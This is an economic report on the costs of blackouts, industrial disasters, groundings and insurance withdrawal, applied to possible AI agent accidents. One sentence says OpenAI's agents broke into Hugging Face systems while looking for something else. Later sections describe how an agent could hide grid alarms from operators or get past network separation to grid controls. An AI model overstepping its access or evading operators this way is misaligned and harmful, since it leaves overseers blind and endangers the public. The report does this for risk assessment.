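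Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines shut down after touching overgrown trees. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded, but each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Smaller lines began to fail at 3:39, and sixteen eventually did. Just before 4:06 another major line shut down because its protective relay, which disconnects the line when it detects a fault, registered heavy flow and low voltage as a short circuit. Other relays then disconnected lines for the same reason across a widening area, too fast for anyone to intervene. About seven minutes later, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants were offline.

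The task force calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of its customers' demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last major line failed. The blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much. FirstEnergy had no automatic system for cutting demand, and its operators did not try to do it by hand. Automatic cuts helped keep most of New England supplied.

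Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The task force estimated total costs in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion, or roughly $7 billion to $18 billion in today's prices. In Canada, GDP fell by 0.7 per cent in August, workers lost a net 18.9 million hours, and shipments from Ontario's factories fell by C$2.3 billion. These Canadian figures overlap, so they can't be added together.

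### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. A panel of 49 experts, led by engineers from two unaffected countries, investigated it for ten months.

This time the cause was excessive voltage. Generators disconnect when the voltage passes a set limit, to prevent damage to equipment. Grids hold the voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth through the lines without doing useful work. Many generators absorb it while they run, so when one disconnects, the voltage rises and can pass the limit of another generator.

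According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the cascade started with three large losses of generation in southern and western Spain. Spain lost 355 megawatts at 12:32:57, another 727 megawatts 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts a second after that. Together, these losses equalled about 8 per cent of the country's demand. By 12:33:21, all the ordinary lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

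The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators cut out. Many wind and solar plants could not respond to a change in voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Spain also had shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, but staff switched them on and off manually. Only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

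The automatic systems for shedding demand in Spain and Portugal worked as designed but did not help, because engineers had built them for a shortage of power. Disconnecting customers could have prevented the collapse in Ohio, but it does not lower a voltage that is already too high, which was the problem in Spain.

Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. The panel's published findings cover the technical causes rather than the cost, but the cost can be roughly estimated from the electricity that customers did not receive.

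### The value of lost load

Economists put a money value on each unit of electricity that customers want but cannot get, and call it the value of lost load. It is far higher than the price of the electricity, because it stands for what people and firms lose without it. The loss from a blackout is then:

loss = power not supplied × hours × value of lost load

If a region lost 60,000 megawatts of power for 24 hours, it would go without 1.44 million megawatt-hours of electricity. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the loss would be $14.4 billion.

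Power came back in stages after the Iberian blackout. If it returned at a steady pace, the same value gives a loss of about $2.4 billion. The loss would have been $4.8 billion if nobody had power until the last hour of the restoration.

The $10,000 value is uncertain. Analysts usually estimate such values by asking customers what an outage would cost them, what they would pay to avoid it, or what payment they would accept to endure it. The consultancy Brattle surveyed Texas households and businesses and estimated about $35,000 per megawatt-hour for a one-hour outage across the state's main grid. The grid operator recommended that figure for planning, according to Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024). At that value, the estimated loss from the Iberian blackout would be $8 billion to $17 billion.

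Much of the variation comes from who loses power. Households report low costs, so a blackout that mainly affects them has a low average value of lost load. Small businesses can have extremely high values, which Brattle's *Value of Lost Load (VOLL) Study for the ERCOT Region* attributes mainly to how little electricity they use. For example, a café that loses only $500 of sales in an hour, when it would have used 10 kilowatt-hours, has a value of lost load of $50,000 per megawatt-hour.

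An estimate of $10,000 per megawatt-hour looks reasonable for an outage of about a day when compared with the 2003 blackout. If customers in that blackout were without power for a day on average, the official range of losses works out to between $4,800 and $12,000 per megawatt-hour in today's prices. The comparison is rough because the average duration is a guess, and the range leaves out Canadian losses while the megawatt total includes Ontario's.

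### Why longer outages need different values

For some losses, the fiftieth hour without power costs less than the first, which a single value does not reflect. A factory may lose a batch of chemicals in the first second and have no further losses after that. Very short interruptions are therefore expensive in total. *Business Blackout* (2015), produced by the insurance market Lloyd's of London with the University of Cambridge, cites an estimate that power interruptions cost the United States about $96 billion a year (range $36 billion to $156 billion). Interruptions of five minutes or less account for two-thirds of that cost.

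Other losses begin only when backup supplies run out. Mobile phone masts work for some hours on batteries. Hospitals have diesel generators, but these need fuel, and filling stations cannot pump it without electricity. Card payments and most cash machines stop working, so people cannot use the money in their bank accounts to buy food. Water pumps fail and sewage works overflow. By then even a firm with its own generator may have to close, because its staff cannot get to work or its toilets do not flush.

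Suppose the value of lost load is $10,000 per megawatt-hour on the first day and doubles from the second day, once water and payment systems have failed. Losing 60 gigawatts for three days would then cost $72 billion, compared with $43.2 billion if the value stayed constant. The doubling is an invented figure used for illustration, and some of the lost business would return later. A survey about a one-hour outage cannot show how much the value would rise, because customers answering it have no reason to consider losing their water supply.

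### A scenario lasting weeks

*Business Blackout* describes a scenario in which a power cut lasts for weeks. In it, attackers hide malicious software in the control rooms of American power plants and use it one July to wreck 50 large generators. The damage sets off a cascade of failures like the one in 2003 and cuts power to 93 million people across fifteen states and Washington DC, an area that accounts for 32 per cent of the country's economic output.

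Half the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The outage lasts longer because companies with undamaged generators are afraid to reconnect them until they understand what destroyed the others.

The researchers calculated three variants, in 2015 dollars, with GDP at risk measured over five years.

| | Mildest | Middle | Most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
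| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90 per cent have power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Direct loss of revenue | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| GDP at risk | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Insured loss | $21 billion | $40 billion | $71 billion |

The top figure is about $1.4 trillion in today's prices, or roughly 1 per cent of what the American economy would have produced over those five years. Most of the difference between the variants comes from the length and extent of the outage. The total time that places spend without power is 3.7 times as large in the most extreme variant as in the mildest, and so is the direct loss. GDP at risk rises slightly more, by a factor of 4.2. If it had risen only in proportion to the outage, it would have reached about $890 billion.

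The remaining $130 billion or so comes from indirect losses. The researchers assumed that while the power was off, exports from the affected area would stop, and consumption and labour productivity there would fall by half. They also assumed that market confidence would drop by 5 per cent in the mildest variant and 20 per cent in the most extreme. In the longest outage, firms move elsewhere and foreign investors choose other countries. These assumptions are plausible, but nobody can check them against experience because no modern economy has gone through such an event.

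The choice of total matters even more than the choice of variant. In the most extreme case, the direct loss is about $6,200 per megawatt-hour not supplied, in line with the 2003 figures, while GDP at risk is about $28,000 per megawatt-hour. A headline figure of $1 trillion includes several years of slower recovery, so it is not directly comparable with the $4 billion to $10 billion for 2003.

Lloyd's presents the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction. The researchers called it improbable but technically possible, and placed it within the 1-in-200-year standard for events that insurers must be able to withstand. When they wrote, no cyberattack had ever caused catastrophic losses at many companies at once, so the probability estimate rests on expert judgement.

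### How an AI agent could reach a grid

Grids have relied on automation for decades. Software estimates the state of the network and adjusts generators to match demand, and relays disconnect faulty lines without human approval. Most of these systems follow fixed rules that engineers can test. Neither the 2003 nor the 2025 investigation listed AI among the causes. Grid companies use machine learning mainly to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. There is little public evidence that they give AI agents authority to switch equipment.

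The Iberian blackout may increase the pressure to grant that authority, because people were too slow to connect the shunt reactors. But an ordinary controller that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a limit would react sooner than an AI agent and be much easier to test. The expert panel noted that its recommended solutions were already technically feasible.

An agent could cause serious harm without controlling any grid equipment. A utility might have one sort alarms so that operators see only the important ones. If it wrongly classed a series of line failures as duplicates, the operators would be unaware of them, as FirstEnergy's were. They would have even less reason to suspect a problem, because a few harmless alarms would still be coming through.

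If an agent did control equipment, the cost of an error would depend on whether the outage spread. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, wrongly cutting off 1,500 megawatts for six hours would cost $90 million. If the same error set off a cascade that cut off 61,800 megawatts for a day, it would cost about $14.8 billion.

An agent could also break into a grid's computer systems, either because a human attacker directed it there or because it was looking for something else, as OpenAI's agents were at Hugging Face. It would not need to understand the grid to disrupt it. FirstEnergy's servers failed because of a software fault and an overload of unprocessed data, and an agent that flooded such a system with requests might cause a similar failure.

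Water supply failures are less likely than power cuts to spread between cities, because most cities have their own pumps and treatment works. An agent that managed a city's water system badly could make many people ill, but would usually harm only that city. This protection is weaker if hundreds of water companies buy the same agent.

### What stands in the way

Utilities commonly keep the networks that control equipment separate from their office networks, which carry email and connect to the internet. An agent confined to the office network can then steal documents but cannot open a circuit breaker. The separation is rarely perfect. In *Business Blackout*, the attackers' possible routes include control systems that engineers can reach remotely and laptops that staff carry between plants. A utility that wants an agent to help run its grid must also connect the agent to the control network,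 which removes part of the separation.

Manual operation also makes it harder for an AI system to cause damage, because software cannot operate a device that only a person can switch, and people can often keep a plant running when its computers fail. But manual operation slowed the response in Spain, so a utility has to decide for each device whether speed or isolation matters more.

Physical protection can work even after an intruder has taken over the computers. In the scenario, protective relays prevent damage at 57 per cent of the control rooms that the attackers infect. During the 2003 blackout, relays spread the outage by disconnecting healthy lines, but this also protected equipment from damage, which is one reason power could return within days.

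The variety of equipment also limits an attack. The region in the scenario has 676 large generators, owned by about 150 companies, and in the two milder variants the researchers assumed that only 10 per cent were vulnerable. An agent that adapted its method to each plant might raise that share, but it would still need to learn how unfamiliar machinery behaves, often without being able to practise on it.

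These obstacles make a blackout of hours or a few days much easier to imagine than one of several weeks. To cause the shorter blackout, an agent would need to mislead operators or disconnect equipment when the grid was already under strain. To cause losses on the scale described in *Business Blackout*, it would have to destroy dozens of generators at almost the same time, in plants owned by many companies. Restart procedures could not shorten the months needed to replace those generators.

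## The cost of nuclear, chemical and oil accidents

Some industrial accidents do damage that lasts for decades. The best-known examples are the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal. For each, the highest serious cost figure is two to almost fifty times the lowest, mainly because the figures count different things.

### Chernobyl

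On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine tested a reactor with safety systems switched off. The reactor exploded and burned, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. According to *Chernobyl* (2005), a World Health Organization news release, radiation had directly killed fewer than 50 people by mid-2005 and could eventually kill up to 4,000. Estimates based on other models of radiation risk reach 90,000 deaths.

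The often-quoted $700 billion estimate for Chernobyl comes from Samet and Seo (2016), *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster*. They reviewed 20 reports with very different totals. One of the lowest, about $15 billion, came from a Soviet conference in 1988 and included the lost reactor, relocation, medical care, decontamination and replacement power. None of the reports gave a comprehensive total for all the affected countries over 30 years, so Samet and Seo extrapolated one.

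Belarus had put its losses from 1986 to 2015 at $235 billion. Ukraine had estimated $198 billion over 25 years, which Samet and Seo scaled up to about $240 billion for 30 years. Radiation had reached some ten million people, about a third of them in each of Belarus, Ukraine and Russia, so they multiplied one country's loss by three:

$235 billion × 3 = $705 billion, or about $700 billion

A third of the total therefore depends on the assumption that Russia lost as much as Belarus. Adding only the two national estimates gives $433 billion. Scaling up the Ukrainian figure was also largely unnecessary, because $164 billion of it was indirect losses already counted through 2015. Samet and Seo call their total uncertain but argue that the evidence supports a cost of hundreds of billions. In a statement on USC Today, his university's news site, Samet attributed the $700 billion to an "extensive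 review of the literature", which makes the figure sound more certain than it is.

Belarus's $235 billion estimate is mostly a forecast. Tsybulka and Shmeleva (2026), in *Социально-экономические последствия катастрофы на Чернобыльской АЭС для Республики Беларусь*, explain that its compilers added up the losses so far, projected others to 2015 and valued them in 1992 prices. Only $29 billion of the total falls between 1986 and 1990. More than four-fifths, $192 billion, is the extra cost of dealing with the consequences. The largest item is $86 billion for implementing a law on victims' benefits. Samet and Seo note that economists treat compensation as a transfer from one party to another, not as a cost of the disaster.

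Belarus seems to have spent much less than forecast. The forecast put the extra costs from 1991 to 2000 at $94 billion, but the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, reported total spending of $13 billion from 1991 to 2003. This suggests that the $235 billion is not the amount Belarus actually spent. Spending is an imperfect measure of harm, however, since a family still lives on contaminated land if the state cannot afford to relocate them.

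The exchange rate accounts for some of the difference. The compilers converted roubles at a special rate of 25 to the dollar, set on 1 June 1992. A month later, Russia's central bank set its official rate at about 125. At that rate, the $235 billion would be $47 billion, which may be too low because a rouble bought more at home than its dollar value bought abroad. Comparing the loss with national income avoids this problem. The $29 billion was just over 17 per cent of five years' national income, so the full $235 billion would be about seven years' income.

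The estimates also differ on the cost of illness. Samet and Seo consider health the largest indirect cost, but it accounts for only $1.9 billion of the Belarusian total of $235 billion, or less than 1 per cent. This may be partly because other reports count some of the benefits as health spending. Depression and anxiety, probably the most widespread long-term effects, are largely missing from the estimates. A Belarusian state academy nevertheless repeated the $235 billion figure in a brief for political lectures in April 2026, according to Pozirk's *Management Academy assesses damage from Chernobyl accident at $235 billion*.

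### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The earthquake and tsunami left about 19,000 people dead or missing. The government has attributed only one death, a worker's lung cancer, to radiation from the plant. The evacuation was deadlier than the radiation. Fukushima Prefecture counts more than 2,300 deaths linked to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among elderly people who had to leave hospitals and care homes.

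The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident has almost quadrupled. *東京電力の賠償費用等の見通しと交付国債の発行限度額の見直しについて* (2023), a paper from the industry ministry (METI), gives totals of ¥6 trillion in 2011–12, ¥11 trillion in 2013, ¥21.5 trillion in 2016 and ¥23.4 trillion in 2023. The latest total consists of ¥9.2 trillion in compensation for victims, ¥4 trillion for decontamination, ¥2.2 trillion for storing contaminated soil and ¥8 trillion for decommissioning the plant, which was first estimated at ¥1 trillion.

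The Japan Center for Economic Research (JCER), a private think tank, has published much higher figures. Its first estimate, in May 2011, was ¥5.7 trillion to ¥20 trillion, according to *Fukushima crisis estimated to cost from 5.7 trillion yen to 20 trillion*. That calculation assumed that the state or the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), would buy the land within 20 kilometres, because nobody had yet estimated the cost of cleaning it. By March 2019 the centre's range was ¥35 trillion to ¥81 trillion. Komori, in *Think tank puts cost to address nuke disaster up to 81 trillion*, compares two of its cases with the ministry's 2016 estimate, here in trillions of yen:

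| | Ministry | JCER, water released into the sea | JCER, water treated and disposed of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decommissioning and contaminated water | 8 | 11 | 51 |
| Compensation | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Decontamination | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 22 | 41 | 81 |

In JCER's most expensive case, ¥40 trillion was for contaminated water. TEPCO began releasing treated water into the Pacific in August 2023, so the ¥41 trillion case is now the better comparison. Decontamination accounts for nearly three-quarters of the remaining gap between JCER's estimate and the ministry's, because JCER included the cost of disposing of removed soil. The ministry's total also leaves out most decontamination in the worst-affected zone, which the state pays for separately.

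The cheapest case, at ¥35 trillion, involved enclosing the plant in concrete and leaving the melted fuel inside. The Japan Center for Economic Research's *Accident Cleanup Costs Rising to 35-80 Trillion Yen in 40 Years* states that this figure covers costs only up to 2050, with later disposal undecided. Residents objected to enclosing the plant because it would have meant giving up hope of going home.

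Neither total includes the cost of replacement energy. Japan idled all its other reactors for about three years, so its utilities burned more imported fuel. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) cites an estimate of ¥7.3 trillion for fuel. The utilities would have needed some of that fuel anyway, so only part of that sum is a cost of the accident.

Actual spending on the Fukushima disaster had reached ¥12.1 trillion by 2022, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022). The largest uncertainty is the cost of the remaining work. The three reactors contain about 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris, and two trial retrievals removed less than 4 grams in total, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. TEPCO does not expect to begin full removal at one of the reactors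 before fiscal 2037. According to The Japan News editorial *TEPCO's Restructuring Plan* (2026), decommissioning will unavoidably cost more than ¥8 trillion.

TEPCO is due to pay about ¥17 trillion, or 73 per cent, of the official total (The Japan News, *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete*, 2026). Paying this at the planned ¥500 billion a year would take 34 years. The state has advanced the money for compensation and decontamination, and hopes to recover ¥4 trillion by selling its TEPCO shares. At their average price in fiscal 2025, the shares would raise only about ¥1 trillion. Japan's Board of Audit calculates that the state will recover its money by fiscal 2050 if everything goes to plan, but only by 2065 if the share price and TEPCO's special payments stay at their current levels (日本時事新聞, *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院*, 2026).

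Exchange rates also complicate international comparisons. *Japan doubles cost estimate for Fukushima cleanup* (Yamaguchi, 2016) converted nearly ¥22 trillion into $190 billion. At ¥150 to the dollar, the larger official total of ¥23.4 trillion is only $156 billion.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, cement at the bottom of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico failed to keep out oil and gas. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP, had misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem. Gas rose to the rig and exploded, killing 11 workers, and the safety valves on the seabed failed to seal the well. Oil flowed for 87 days. US government scientists estimated the total at 4.9 million barrels, though a court later adopted a lower figure.

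BP's estimate of its costs doubled within eight years. The company set aside $32 billion in July 2010 and raised that to $41 billion by the end of the year. By January 2018 the estimate was about $65 billion, including the clean-up, compensation to businesses and individuals, fines, and a settlement of $20.8 billion with the federal government and five states.

These payments do not measure the damage. The $5.5 billion civil penalty in the settlement was a punishment and did not have to match anyone's loss. BP's total also leaves out the losses of people who received nothing. A broader estimate by Lee, Garza-Gomez and Lee, published in an accounting journal in 2018, put the cost of the spill at about $145 billion. If that is right, BP paid about 45 per cent of it.

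Tax relief reduced BP's share further. In 2016 the company estimated its costs at $61.6 billion before tax and about $44 billion after tax, so the public effectively covered more than a quarter of them.

Damage to nature is especially hard to price because things like a healthy seabed are not bought or sold. Bishop and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2017, asked American households what they would pay to prevent a spill similar to Deepwater Horizon. The average was $153 per household, or $17.2 billion nationwide. This estimate depends on people answering realistically about a hypothetical payment, but leaving out damage to nature would value it at zero.

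### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released about 40 tonnes of gas over crowded neighbourhoods. The plant belonged to an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which blamed sabotage. Other investigators blamed poor maintenance and design. Several safety systems were out of service, including the refrigeration unit meant to keep the tank cold.

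The Indian authorities eventually accepted 5,295 claims for deaths. Amnesty International estimates that more than 20,000 people died, including those who died of their injuries in later years. Yet Union Carbide settled all claims in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of the $3.3 billion that the Indian government originally demanded.

The figure was low partly because the settlement came before anyone had finished counting the victims. India's Supreme Court justified the amount by assuming about 3,000 deaths and far fewer injuries than the authorities later recognised. More than 570,000 people eventually had their claims accepted, so an equal split would have given each little more than $800. In 2010 the government asked the court to order a further payment of more than $1 billion, but the court refused in 2023.

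The victims' poverty also held the figure down. Compensation based on lost earnings is small when the dead earned little, and the value of a statistical life has the same weakness, because poor people cannot pay as much for safety. In 1984 American output per person was about sixty times India's. If the value of a life is scaled to output per person, $10 million for an American becomes about $170,000 for an Indian. The 5,295 deaths would then be valued at $0.9 billion, instead of $53 billion at the American value.

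Without correction, these methods would make putting a dangerous plant in a poor district look cheaper than making it safe. Economists can avoid this by using the same value for every life or by reporting deaths separately from financial losses. Illness needs similar treatment, because when a labourer can no longer work, his family may lose its entire income, yet that loss adds almost nothing to the national total.

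Some of the harm appeared only in the next generation. McCord and colleagues (2023) compared people born in and around Bhopal in 1985 with people born at other times or farther away. Men who had been in the womb during the leak had less education and were more likely to have a disability that limited their work. The 1989 settlement could not have included these losses, because the victims were still small children.

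### The four accidents compared

The table converts each estimate into approximate current dollars, using ¥150 to the dollar for Fukushima. It treats Samet and Seo's total as entirely in 1992 prices because they obtained it by tripling the Belarusian figure.

| Accident | Lower and higher estimates | Share of national GDP | Duration | Share paid by the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | $42 billion (Soviet conference); $1.6 trillion (Samet and Seo) | About seven years' national income, on Belarus's own estimate for itself | Exclusion zone still in place after 40 years | None, as the state owned the plant |
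| Fukushima, 2011 | $156 billion (METI); $540 billion (JCER's highest) | 5%; 16% | Decommissioning likely to run past 2051 | 73% of the official total, if TEPCO keeps to its plan |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | $90 billion (BP's costs); $195 billion (Lee and colleagues) | 0.4%; 1% | 87 days of leakage, payments into the 2030s | 45% of the higher estimate, before tax relief |
| Bhopal, 1984 | $1.3 billion (settlement); $10 billion (India's claim) | 0.2%; 1.6% | Toxic waste on the site for 40 years | 14% of India's claim |

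Bhopal probably killed far more people than Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima combined, but it has by far the lowest cost of the three. Deepwater Horizon's costs were large partly because its victims could sue a wealthy company in American courts. A ranking of accidents by cost therefore partly reflects which victims could obtain compensation.

### Why the costs lasted

The two nuclear accidents were expensive mainly because contamination stopped people from using land. Belarus withdrew 264,500 hectares from farming and valued the lost land at $15.2 billion and the lost harvests at $10.3 billion. These sums may overlap, since the value of farmland comes largely from what it can grow. In Fukushima Prefecture, about 309 square kilometres were still closed to residents in December 2025. Evacuees need homes and incomes while the land remains closed, and few return once they have settled elsewhere.

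A long clean-up also keeps adding costs for years after the accident. In the year to March 2026, fifteen years after the Fukushima meltdowns, TEPCO made a net loss of ¥454 billion because of decommissioning charges, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Swings into Annual Net Loss* (2026). The accident also led to the shutdown of undamaged plants in Japan, and replacing their energy added to the cost. Illness mattered most at Bhopal, where it did far more harm than the settlement reflects.

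A small annual loss can add up to more than a large, short one if it continues for long enough. An outage that costs $1 billion a day for two weeks costs $14 billion in total, less than the $40 billion from damage that costs $1 billion a year for 40 years. Economists usually discount later losses, which means giving them less weight, but at 3 per cent a year the longer damage still comes to about $23 billion.

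### What an AI accident would share

Most damage to software is short-lived by comparison, because a clean copy of a program works as well as the original. Maersk rebuilt its computers in ten days after NotPetya. If an AI agent only stops computers from working, and the owners have intact backups, the loss should resemble that of a cyberattack more than that of Chernobyl, which made a city uninhabitable.

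Corrupted records are expensive to repair when nobody knows which ones are wrong. Suppose a health service has ten million patient files, and an agent that updates them introduces an error into one file in a thousand. If nobody notices for six months and the service keeps its backups for only 90 days, every backup contains errors, and staff have to check all the files. At $15 a file, that costs $150 million, or $15,000 for each of the 10,000 errors. Decontamination crews face a similar problem when they have to survey a whole district to find the dangerous patches. A complete log of the agent's changes, stored where the agent cannot edit it, would let staff check only the files it had changed.

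Nobody can undo the theft of a secret, but the secret may lose its value over time. The lasting harm depends on what the agent took, so a small breach can matter more than a large one. A company can replace a stolen password within hours, but a weapon design may remain useful to a rival state for decades, and a patient cannot change a medical history that criminals have copied.

Physical damage caused by an AI system could last as long as in any of the four accidents, because it would still come from machinery or chemicals. An agent told to reduce a chemical plant's electricity bill might switch off a refrigeration unit that seemed unnecessary. If a dangerous tank then overheated and injured people, their injuries would be as hard to heal as if a human operator had switched off the unit.

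An AI accident could also create a cost like that of replacing the energy from reactors shut down after a nuclear accident. If a serious accident led thousands of firms to switch off similar agents, they would have to have people or older software do the agents' work. That would be cheap while firms still had staff who knew how to do it, but much more expensive once they had dismissed those staff. Training replacements could take longer than repairing the agents.

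## Shutdowns, withdrawn insurance and who pays after an accident

The response to an accident can cost more than the accident itself. Regulators may stop every machine of the same type, insurers may withdraw their cover, and customers may avoid products that work. These losses depend more on how widely people use the technology than on how much the accident destroyed.

### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

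A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Within days of the second crash, regulators around the world grounded almost 400 aircraft. The American ban lasted 20 months.

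If each aircraft was worth about $50 million and each life is valued at $10 million, the direct loss was about $3.6 billion. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its own costs at $18.6 billion, about five times the direct loss. That total included $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and about $4 billion for halting and restarting production. The compensation overlaps with the airlines' own losses.

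The halt in production also hurt Boeing's suppliers. Steven Mnuchin, then US Treasury Secretary, said the halt could lower American growth in 2020 by as much as half a percentage point, or about $107 billion. The pandemic sharply reduced air travel two months later, so nobody could check his forecast.

The grounding also prevented deaths. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. At $1.8 billion each, those crashes would have cost $27 billion. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Grounding it after the first crash would have idled fewer aircraft and saved the 157 people who died in the second.

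An AI developer that knows which version of an agent is faulty can withdraw only that version. If nobody knows why the agent failed, regulators may have to stop every agent built on the same model.

### Terrorism insurance after 11 September 2001

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurance contracts normally covered terrorism, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (2001), testimony from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The attacks left insurers facing claims of about $40 billion, the largest insured loss until then, as PropertyCasualty360's *Lack Of Terrorism Cover Lamented* (2002) reports. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, began to exclude terrorism. The insurers could not carry the risk alone, so they excluded it too, which passed it on to their customers. The insurers believed they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how much they would cost, according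 to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2002).

A developer usually needs a bank loan to build an office tower, and the bank requires insurance. Without terrorism cover, the bank may refuse the loan, leaving the builders without work even though the project was never attacked. PropertyCasualty360's *GAO* (2002) describes property owners and lenders who struggled to find enough cover at any price.

Airlines had a similar problem after the September 11 attacks. The US government grounded flights that day, and about a week later insurers announced that they would cancel most cover for war and terrorism. Governments replaced the cover so that airlines could keep flying. Trout and colleagues write that the loss of cover grounded commercial aviation, but the first grounding came before the insurers' announcement. In November 2002 Congress passed a law under which the federal government shares large terrorism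 losses with insurers.

The economic cost of the withdrawal of insurance is unclear. In early 2002 the GAO warned that the withdrawal could slow the recovery, but did not measure the effect. The recession that had begun in March 2001 ended that November, and the economy grew in 2002 while terrorism cover was still scarce.

Estimates of the total later losses from the 9/11 attacks also differ widely. A study in *Economic Policy Review*, quoted in Planetizen's *Measuring The Effects Of 9/11 On New York City* (2002), put the physical damage at $21.6 billion and the lost lifetime earnings of the dead at $7.8 billion. It estimated that workers in the city's hardest-hit industries lost another $3.6 billion to $6.4 billion in earnings by June 2002, or 12 to 22 per cent of the first two losses combined.

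The New York City Partnership, a business group, put the total at $83 billion, according to an abstract from NCJRS, a US government research library. If the direct loss was $29.4 billion, as in the other study, later losses were almost twice that. The $83 billion estimate covered more kinds of loss but relied on preliminary information. In today's prices it is about $150 billion, the same total that Trout and colleagues use.

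### From $100 billion to several trillion

Trout and colleagues argue that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, erase several trillion dollars of US GDP over five years. For example, AI agents at a large payment company might corrupt millions of accounts. Other firms would then lose trust in their own agents, and insurers would rush to exclude AI from their policies. Purchasing departments would refuse to approve uninsured agents, so adoption would stop or reverse. Investors would no longer expect the sales that were supposed to pay for new data centres and would withdraw their money.

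The report gives no calculation for the trillions, but refers to two cyber stress tests from 2014 and 2015 and to the aftermath of the 2001 attacks. The 2015 test is *Business Blackout*, a scenario in which a power cut lasts for weeks. The report is also inconsistent about where the loss would fall, because another passage gives the trillions as the combined loss for North America and Europe. The table shows what $100 billion of direct damage would become if the wider loss grew in the same proportion as in three earlier cases.

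| Case | Direct loss | Wider loss | Ratio | Wider loss from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 2001 (Trout and colleagues) | $56 billion | $150 billion, including the direct loss | 2.7 | $270 billion |
| *Business Blackout*, most extreme variant | $223 billion | $1,024 billion, GDP at risk | 4.6 | $460 billion |
| Boeing 737 MAX | $3.6 billion | $107 billion, from Mnuchin's forecast | 30 | $3 trillion |

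Only the 737 MAX ratio gives an estimate in the trillions, and it is a poor guide to a larger disaster because the cost of a shutdown does not grow in proportion to the damage. Grounding the fleet would have cost about the same if the crashes had killed twice as many people.

A better test starts with what AI is expected to add to the economy. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that AI could raise US GDP by up to 5.4 per cent over ten years. If that gain arrived evenly, it would add 0.54 per cent of GDP in the first year, 1.08 per cent in the second, and so on. Halting all progress for five years would then forgo:

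0.54 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 8.1 per cent of a year's GDP, or about $2.4 trillion

If progress stopped for one year and then resumed at the old pace, GDP would be 0.54 per cent lower in each of the five years, a total of about $0.8 trillion.

Lower investment would add to this. The report puts spending on AI infrastructure at about $400 billion a year, and spending has risen since. Halving $400 billion for five years would remove $1 trillion of spending, although output would fall by less because many of the chips are imported. A loss of several trillion dollars is possible, but only with an almost complete halt lasting for years. Much of that loss would be forecast growth that never happened, and the forecast may be too optimistic.

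The evidence on investment is stronger than the evidence on insurance. According to Trout and colleagues, the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 share index since ChatGPT appeared, while consumers spend only about $12 billion a year on AI services. Investment on that scale depends on confidence in future sales, and a disaster could destroy that confidence. But if AI shares are already overpriced, a disaster might only make an inevitable fall happen sooner.

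In surveys that the report cites, about 60 per cent of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they feared errors, and more than 90 per cent wanted insurance designed for generative AI. But business spending on the most advanced AI still grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025, when little such insurance was available.

The report's own estimate of what poor insurance would cost without a disaster is much smaller, about $200 billion of GDP after ten years. The researchers obtained it by changing one input to the IMF's model, a score for how well prepared the country is for AI. They did not have the full model, so they assumed the gain from AI would change in proportion to the score.

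They also warn that an accident could set adoption back a decade, as they say Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But American utilities were already ordering far fewer reactors in the years before that accident, partly because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity.

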